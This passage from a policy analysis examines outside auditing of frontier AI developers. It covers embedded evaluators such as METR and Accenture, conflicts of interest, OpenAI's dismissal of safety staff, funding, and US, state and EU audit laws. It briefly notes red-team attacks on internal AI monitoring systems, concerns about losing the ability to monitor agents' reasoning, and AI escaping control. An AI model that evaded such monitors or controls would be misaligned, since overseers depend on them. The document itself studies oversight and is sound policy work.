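In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators such as METR continuing access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. The negotiations were difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 15 October Anthropic announced METR's terms and a plan for three tiers of access.

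| Tier | Work and access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Investigations with a narrow scope | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge in public |
| Third (METR) | Access close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Anthropic has given six METR employees hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the company can require narrow redactions on grounds such as customer data, privileged information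 and certain details of model architecture. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

That right is valuable because it lets readers know when METR thinks something important is missing, though not what it is. The excluded subjects could also matter. If lawyers lead an internal inquiry into an incident, much of the record may be privileged, and METR might not see it. A model's architecture can affect whether it reasons in text that people can read, which is relevant to how well anyone can monitor it.

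Anthropic chose METR, and METR covers its own costs. The day before the announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. The terms at least partly meet the proposals on publication and openness. However, the critic Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors, whereas METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it.

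SecureBio has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters. The public has an interest in that review, but Anthropic can decide whether SecureBio publishes it. Some biological details would be dangerous to publish, which is a good reason to redact them, but not to let Anthropic withhold the whole review. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current one.

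### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic announced its agreement with Accenture on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red teaming, testing safeguards and assessing whether models behave as intended. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

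Accenture also makes money by helping companies use Anthropic's models. In December 2025 Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint business group, under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. The two companies planned to develop products together for banks, health services and governments. If Faculty's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe in hospitals, they would damage a product their own employer sells to hospitals. The evaluators might report it anyway, but an official reading a favourable report could not easily rule out that the sales business had influenced it.

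A week before its deal with Anthropic, Accenture made a similar one with OpenAI to train hundreds of thousands of its workers on ChatGPT Enterprise, according to iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude*. Accenture therefore depends less on Anthropic than the Anthropic deal alone suggests, but it has a commercial interest in the success of both companies. Anthropic expects Accenture to evaluate other developers as well.

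Anthropic argues, plausibly, that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate models. A consultant who has installed AI agents in a bank may know which permissions staff give them in practice. Accenture could reduce the conflict of interest by keeping Faculty's evaluators away from Claude sales and not tying their pay or promotion to those sales. Using separate firms for evaluation and sales would be safer still. American law already bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

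Accenture's access is also less certain than METR's. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic said in September that embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's", but that the details were still being worked out. In October it said that all its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. An agency that receives a report from Accenture should therefore ask what access and publication rights Accenture had when it did the work.

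### The evaluators' open letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is an association of evaluation organisations. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and staff of METR, SecureBio and FAR.AI, signed in a personal capacity. They set five conditions:

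1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier developer owns or governs them or has other significant business with them, and they accept no reward that depends on their findings.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Each developer embeds several organisations with expertise in different risks. Evaluators can explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's employees.
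3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak promptly and without a filter to the company's board, and they publish their evidence after a time-limited redaction process. Redactions may protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Developers do not punish evaluators for reasonable methods or unflattering conclusions, including through lawsuits, and evaluators can be confident that their funding will continue.
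5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data, tools and premises as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, and can talk to staff in private. The only exceptions protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

Accenture fails the first condition because of its other business with Anthropic. Direct payment would not disqualify it, since the letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings. SecureBio does not have full editorial control if it needs approval to publish. METR comes closest to meeting the conditions, but it lacks access to model architecture and privileged information, which the exceptions in the fifth condition do not fully cover. Many of the signatories lead or work for organisations that could do this work, so they have an interest in conditions that exclude large consultancies. The condition on other business is still sensible,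 for the reason the hospital example shows.

### The AEF-1 standard and its gaps

The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's voluntary standard for independent evaluations, as an example of such terms. One condition is that the developer "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must also clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, including equity stakes and whether any evaluation staff also work for the developer or its direct competitors. Finally, it must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

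*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that these conditions miss several common conflicts. The employment question covers only current jobs, so a person who left the developer last month, or who has an offer to join it next month, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

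This gap mattered in METR's November 2026 assessment of how AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which involved an evaluator who was discussing a job with the company. METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment, which was correct under the standard. It also disclosed the talks, which the question did not require, so readers could take them into account. However, disclosure does not remove the evaluator's incentive to please a future employer, and METR could have taken the person off the assessment.

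AEF-1 also does not expressly prevent a developer's competitor from controlling the evaluator. In November OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. An investment without control is a weaker conflict, though OpenAI might reasonably hesitate to show its most sensitive research to a company that a rival partly owns.

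A complete ban on former employees would exclude people who know where a developer keeps its records and which questions to ask, when governments already struggle to find enough experts. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and a recent recruit came from Anthropic, according to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*. A more practical rule would bar auditors from assessing a former employer for a few years, and from assessing any developer with which they are discussing a job. A licensing law could make such a rule binding, whereas AEF-1 applies only to organisations that choose to adopt it.

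### OpenAI's commitments and the October dismissals

Sam Altman said on 12 September that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators more access. At the end of the month, OpenAI signed the White House accord, which included a promise of an external auditor. On 9 October it was still finalising its contracts, and in November it announced the first phase of its embedded assessments.

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believed the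 real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three warned that the dismissals were discouraging their former colleagues from speaking openly.

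OpenAI denied firing the three safety researchers for raising concerns. It first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). On 9 October it added that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three described in their letter. It also said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

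OpenAI did not publish the evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee whose job is to help an auditor might share something that company rules do not allow. Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to withdraw from METR. That does not seem to have happened by 22 October, when METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. One METR employee and one Redwood Research employee carried out the test, though some or all of their work may have taken place before the dismissals.

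The dismissals could make future audits harder, whatever the reason for them. Auditors rely on employees to mention records that nobody thought to request, and employees who are unsure what they may discuss will probably say less. The developer and the auditor can reduce this problem by agreeing in writing, before the work begins, what staff may share. Anthropic's terms for METR's current inquiry into its incidents already let employees share confidential information. Such an agreement should also protect employees who follow it, because the open letter's condition on retaliation covers only the evaluators.

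### Who should pay

A developer can provide a lot of money quickly. Anthropic's share of the Accenture investment averages at least $200 million a year, about 20 times CAISI's annual budget. But an auditor funded this way depends on the developer for its next contract. A long contract that the developer cannot cancel over a critical report would reduce the pressure on the auditor to soften its findings, but the auditor would still have to consider whether the developer would renew it.

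METR relies on donations instead. METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments between February and August 2026. It takes no money from the AI companies it evaluates, and its *Why donate?* explains that it cannot accept donations from their employees or at their direction. If a thorough, continuing audit of one company cost $5 million a year, $71 million would pay for audits of five companies for almost three years, provided METR did nothing else. Money may not be its main constraint. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

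Auditors can also become dependent on their donors. METR's donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Others have close links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has put considerable resources into reducing AI risks. An auditor with such donors may feel pressure to find danger, because alarming results support the donors' priorities. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, is instead concerned that METR is too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent of the company.

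METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable relationships might have to withdraw from an audit. These ties are not evidence that METR has softened any findings, and in May 2026 it publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence on the risks of automated research.

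Transluce, another non-profit evaluator, accepts donations from developers' employees and discloses how much they give. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. The donations were unrestricted, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. It would still have trouble replacing a third of its income if Anthropic's staff stopped giving, so METR's refusal offers stronger protection. But an agency can at least see from Transluce's figures how large the dependence is.

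Developers also let METR use their models for free. OpenAI provided $400,000 worth of use for the Hugging Face inquiry. That is less than 1% of METR's new commitments, so METR could probably have paid for it. But only OpenAI could provide its transcripts and access to its offices. METR therefore depends on developers mainly for access, and would still depend on them if it paid for every test.

An agency that pays the auditor can also choose the auditor and set the questions, which takes three of the five decisions away from the developer. The agency's budget may be too small, as the EU tender suggests, and politicians may cut it. An auditor who depends on one agency may also avoid criticising that agency's policies.

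Developers could instead pay into a common fund. A 2025 proposal on Tech Policy Press calls for a voluntary AI Assessment Fund, for which the Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Companies would then not pay their own auditors directly, but the Forum is an association of developers, so the industry could still influence which auditors get the work. Because the fund would be voluntary, companies could also leave it after a bad report.

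A compulsory levy would prevent that. A levy of 0.05% on a developer with a turnover of $20 billion would raise $10 million a year, as much as CAISI's budget. A public body could then appoint the auditors and assign them to companies. This would need a law and a fair way to distribute the money. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, and a single fund could have that effect if it always hired the same few auditors. Even so, a levy seems the best long-term choice for regular audits, because the auditor's pay would not depend on the developer or on an annual budget debate. Donations would still be useful for research and for investigations that no public body wants to commission.

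### Whether six people are enough

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who follow procedures developed over decades. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents and to leave some important ones unread. He still prefers the arrangement to having none.

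A rough calculation supports him. Anthropic's extended search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. If six people each read 50 transcripts a day for 220 working days, they would read 66,000 in a year, or 0.014% of the total. If they chose the transcripts at random and found no misconduct, they could be 95% confident that it occurred in fewer than about 0.005% of all the transcripts. Almost 22,000 transcripts could still contain misconduct. AI tools can search far more transcripts, but they can also miss incidents.

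A small team can nevertheless find problems that outside testing would miss. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The two-person October exercise at OpenAI also found new weaknesses. Someone who can only send questions to a public model has no contact with these monitoring systems.

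Six people can therefore show that a particular control fails, but they cannot assure a government that all the others work. METR's team will be more useful if it examines a few important controls thoroughly each year and lists in its reports the areas it did not reach. Krell makes a good suggestion that Anthropic should let the team grow as Anthropic's models become more capable, though METR would have to find the people.

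### Relying on a report the agency did not commission

An agency will often receive an audit that a developer arranged for its own purposes. The European Commission has to consider this problem formally, because the AI Act requires the experts it appoints to be independent of developers. The AI Office has published a report on a workshop about how to judge evaluators' independence and qualifications, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Before relying on an outside report, officials in any country could ask the auditor for the following:

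- The contract, with an account of how the developer selected the auditor and whether it had rejected others.
- The share of the auditor's income in the past three years that came from the developer, its employees, its investors and its competitors. The figure should include consulting, sales commissions and free services.
- Any shares, recent jobs, job offers or close personal relationships that connect the people who did the work to the developer.
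- The questions and records the auditor asked for and did not get, and the developer's reasons for refusing.
- The conditions under which the developer can end the auditor's access, and how much notice it must give.
- The full text, sent directly by the auditor, with a list of everything the developer removed and of any earlier reports that it did not allow the auditor to publish.

A contract may forbid the auditor from handing over some of this. The agency can then ask the developer to waive the restriction, and give the report less weight if the developer refuses.

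A report from an auditor with close ties to the developer can still be good evidence of a problem, so officials should not ignore it. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious flaw. An independent auditor would detect the flaw 80% of the time and wrongly report one in 10% of sound models. An auditor who depends on the developer is more reluctant to report flaws, so it would detect the flaw 60% of the time and wrongly report one in 5% of sound models. If the independent auditor finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 9%, but if the dependent auditor finds nothing, it falls only to about 15%. If the dependent auditor reports a flaw, the chance rises to about 84%, compared with 77% for the independent one. Officials can therefore act on a flaw reported by either auditor, but they should repeat the most important tests before relying on a finding of no flaw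 from an auditor that the developer chose and paid.

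## Rules that require companies to hire auditors

Under several new laws and bills, the developer chooses and pays its auditor, but the government requires the audit, sets a standard for it or licenses the people who do it. Illinois has passed the first American law that requires such audits, starting in 2028, and a bill in Congress would go further. Other rules mostly rely on voluntary audits or promises.

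These rules cost governments little because the developers pay the auditors. How well the rules protect the public depends largely on which question the auditor has to answer.

### Compliance and adequacy

An auditor can check compliance, meaning whether a company followed its own safety plan, or adequacy, meaning whether following that plan would keep the risk acceptable.

Suppose a company's plan requires a test of 200 multiple-choice questions about dangerous viruses before every release. If the model scores below 70%, the company may release it without special filters. A new model scores 62%, and the company releases it. A compliance auditor reads the records, repeats the test and gets 61%. The company passes the audit because it did everything it had promised.

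An adequacy auditor asks virologists what an attacker with some training would lack. They say he could look up most of the facts but would get stuck when an experiment failed. The auditor gives the model notes from 50 failed experiments. The model finds the fault in 40, and experienced virologists find it in 25. The company fails the audit because its plan never measured troubleshooting, the skill such an attacker would lack.

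A company can also have an excellent plan and skip half of it. Compliance audits catch this, and they are much easier than adequacy audits because the standard is already written down and a good auditor can check most of the company's compliance from records and interviews. An adequacy audit needs experts in each danger, and someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

A law that requires only compliance audits may also encourage companies to write vague plans. A company that promises to "consider" outside testing can hardly break its promise, but one that promises a three-week test before every release will fail the audit if it allows only two weeks even once.

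### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and transparency laws for large AI developers. The Illinois law goes further by requiring these companies to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

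The Illinois law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Each large developer in Illinois must publish a safety framework and update it annually. The framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models, governs itself and uses outside evaluators. It must also cover models used only internally, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law sets rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, keeping and publishing the audit results.

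The companies also send regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models directly to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. They must report critical safety incidents to that agency and the Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone could die or suffer serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). An emergency agency will probably need technical help to interpret these reports.

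Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The delay makes sense because an auditor needs a published framework and some months of records to check.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. This is an improvement because an auditor who checks whether filters run as promised might catch a lapse like the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters. But an auditor who checks only compliance would not have to check whether working filters blocked the right requests.

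### California and New York: no duty to hire anyone

California approved two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, provides for independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not make hiring one a condition of developing or selling a model. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary.

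The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria for designating auditors. It has to consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the audited company's control. An auditor may accept payment from that company at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the audit's result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an auditor, and in doing so must consider misleading reports, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity, among other things.

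Designated auditors report to the agency and the legislature every year on their methods, funding and governance. They do not have to include their findings about any company, so the state may learn very little about the models from these reports.

Earlier versions of the bill offered companies a much larger reward for taking part. The April 2025 version would have protected a company from civil lawsuits over harm caused by its model if a designated private body had certified the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). An auditor's mistake could then have left victims without compensation. Under the enacted law, an audit done to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit.

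The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that a later version would have created a state commission with two sets of standards. These were minimum standards for compliance with California law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the standards.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A registry should make it easier to find an auditor and to notice one with a poor record. Virginia has also passed a law on independent verification organisations, but DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the law imposes no requirements.

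New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the act has the same basic structure as the California and Illinois laws, with published frameworks and incident reports, but does not require annual independent audits. If a company in New York voluntarily promises outside reviews in its framework, readers can ask whether they took place, but no auditor will report to the state on whether they did.

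### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with tests of models rather than audits of companies. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to test their most capable models themselves and to have independent evaluators test them too. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

The promise has two exceptions. A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator for a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one it has already fully assessed. It also doesn't need one if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

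Both exceptions have a reasonable purpose. Testing every minor update in full would waste the time of the few evaluators, and a developer can't hire an evaluator if none is available. But under the first exception, the developer itself judges whether a new model is similar enough to the old one. The second could also matter a lot, because the field has only a few dozen organisations, and some of them are busy or refuse developers' money.

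The developer's report to the EU AI Office must include any available reports from the outside evaluators, or justify not using evaluators. The Office can question that justification. The code has no fines of its own, but the Commission can fine a developer that breaks the Act.

This kind of outside test provides evidence about adequacy. In the virus example, evaluators who were free to design their own test could find that the model was good at troubleshooting, but they might not learn whether the company followed its release procedure.

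### The three tiers of the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives, which would require both kinds of audit. The bill would apply to developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and would add duties as they get bigger.

| Tier | Size over the past 36 months | Main duties |
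|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model's risk assessments, and report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, and hire a compliance auditor every year |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also hire a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

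A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending thresholds to be placed in a higher tier. A start-up that had raised $15 billion and spent $12 billion of it on AI, but had earned only $40 million, would be in the lowest tier. It would not have to hire an auditor, even if it had one of the most capable models in the world. Congress could fix this by letting high spending alone put a company in a higher tier. As drafted, the bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

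### The annual compliance audit

A large developer would need its first compliance audit within a year of the bill becoming law, or within 90 days of reaching the threshold if that is later. The auditor would judge whether the company had "substantially complied" with its own framework, describe any important deviations and assess the company's internal controls. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the framework.

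The auditor and the developer could not have a financial interest in each other. The developer could pay for the audit, but the payment could not depend on the result. The bill doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would clearly count, but it is less clear whether the rule would exclude Accenture, which sells services built on Anthropic's models, from auditing Anthropic. The audit report would at least have to disclose the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on it.

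The auditor would get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but the developer could restrict note-taking and copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These restrictions protect trade secrets, but they could also leave the auditor unable to prove a finding that the developer disputes, because the auditor would have no copies of the evidence.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would publish a summary and a redacted copy. The bill is less clear about whether the government would see the unredacted text. One provision gives the Under Secretary only the redacted report, while another seems to require the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it redacts. Congress should resolve this before passing the bill, because a developer could otherwise argue that officials have no right to see the most important pages.

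A developer that broke its own framework could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each day the violation continued.

### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. This duty would start one year after the government licensed the first organisation that could take on a client, or 90 days after the developer reached the threshold, whichever was later. The duty would never start if no organisation qualified.

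To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. It would also have to submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, its procedure for correcting problems and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. A general firm could subcontract biology or hacking tests to specialists, but it would remain responsible for the result. The specialists would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest.

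The verifier would assess whether the developer achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm that the model contributes to by helping with certain weapons, engaging in serious harmful conduct without human oversight, or escaping control. The developer's measures are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

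This is an adequacy standard, but a difficult one to apply. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $50 billion a year and has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. If the chance is 6%, the expected damage is $60 billion, and the model fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 6% chance, so two honest verifiers could disagree about whether the model passes.

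The standard also allows a very dangerous model if it is useful enough, even when the people who face the danger get few of the benefits. Officials would do better to set limits on particular risks, such as how much help a model may give a novice with a pathogen, because a verifier could measure that. The bill may offer a way to do this, since it would let the Under Secretary set minimum requirements for assessments.

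### What happens after a bad assessment

Verifiers would have to report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer could not hold back a critical report or negotiate its wording before officials saw it. This would be a considerable improvement on Anthropic's current terms with SecureBio, which let Anthropic control publication.

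If a verifier reports on 1 March that a developer's filters are too weak, the developer has until 15 March to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 31 March the developer has to send the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted report. If officials think a redaction goes too far, the Under Secretary can review it.

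If the verifier learned that an earlier conclusion was no longer valid, it would have seven days to submit a new report. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example to repeat a test.

A developer could be fined for refusing access, missing a deadline or misleading the government in its response, but the section on verifiers sets no fine for ignoring the verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary's regulations could make some corrections compulsory, but the bill leaves this open. As written, a developer could clearly be punished for breaking its own plan, but might face only an embarrassing report if it followed a plan that was inadequate.

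### Keeping the verifiers honest

The developer would still choose and pay its verifier. Regulations would have to cover conflicts of interest and require verifiers to disclose their funding and sources of revenue. Each report would include a signed statement that the verifier had no conflicts. The bill does not prohibit a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a more lenient one, though the regulations could.

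The main safeguard is the threat of losing the licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if, for example, the verifier lost its independence, ignored its own plan or used obsolete methods. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

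This gives verifiers a strong reason to report weaknesses, which might offset their wish to keep the client. It could also lead them to list every possible weakness to protect themselves, making it hard for officials to tell which ones matter. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury.

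The immunity might persuade more organisations to apply. A non-profit with a budget of $20 million could not risk a claim for $1 billion, and insurers might refuse to cover such a claim. But victims usually could not recover anything from a verifier that had merely been careless. Losing its licence would then be almost the only penalty a verifier faced for bad work, and the official who controls licences would be a political appointee of the Secretary of Commerce. CAISI's experience suggests that such an official could come under pressure from the White House. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences, which would reduce this risk somewhat.

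The Government Accountability Office, which investigates public programmes for Congress, would report on the market every year. It would count the licensed verifiers, assess whether they could meet demand and look for threats to their independence. Congress would learn from these reports if, for example, the largest developers all used the same two firms. Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, calls the bill the most complete federal framework for it yet.

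### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if the developer uses it only internally. The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could then ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to present enough evidence to justify the order.

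A final order would last up to 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could lead to ten years in prison.

These powers would replace any other federal action taken against a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so the government could no longer use export controls for that purpose, as it may have done with Anthropic's models in June. The developer would know the reasons for an order, and Congress would get a copy within three days. The Secretary would have to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but not provisional orders, so the public might still learn little.

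### The effect on state laws

The July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). California's SB 813 might survive because it places no duties on developers.

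If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, it would apparently block the Illinois audits due to start in January 2028, but the first federal audits would not be due until July 2028. Congress could prevent this gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal audits begin.

The sponsors had already narrowed the bill's effect on state law after critics called their June draft too broad, according to *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption* (Whitford, 2026). *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel where the argument continued. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, wants one national standard because conflicting state rules cost companies money. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that even a three-year limit on state laws would be too long because "three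 years is a lifetime in AI".

Fiefia nevertheless thinks the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which are the risks the FRONTIER Act covers. The case for a single federal audit is good, since a company gains little from proving the same thing to several states, but it is weaker if the federal audit is less strict than the one it replaces.

### Where the bill stands

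The House referred the bill to the Committee on Energy and Commerce and the Committee on Science, Space and Technology on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). At a conference in September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bills made from the June draft could be combined for a vote in December. Representative Sam Liccardo told the same conference that both large developers and safety advocates supported outside audits.

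The midterm elections in November gave Democrats control of both houses from January, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. On 19 November she published an outline that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

The new version would also add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to introduce it again. The licensing scheme, though detailed, could therefore still change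 a great deal.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the quickest of these arrangements, because its signatories promised to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. It is also the least specific, because it does not name a standard for the audit or require the auditor to be accredited or to report to the government. A company that breaks its promise faces no penalty under the accord.

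A signatory could therefore hire a specialist to spend six months examining all its models, or an accounting firm to spend two weeks checking that managers had signed the right forms. Either would count as an external audit, and the company could keep a bad result private.

OpenAI, which signed the accord, named embedded assessors in November. Embedded assessors can provide better evidence than a short annual audit, but their work doesn't necessarily cover what an auditor would check. For example, an assessor who studies how a model works internally may never look at whether the company followed its release policy. Officials who receive an audit under the accord should first ask which standard the company chose and whether the auditor examined compliance, adequacy or both.

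### The rules compared

| Rule and status | Who is covered | What the outsider examines, and against what | Who sees the report | Penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
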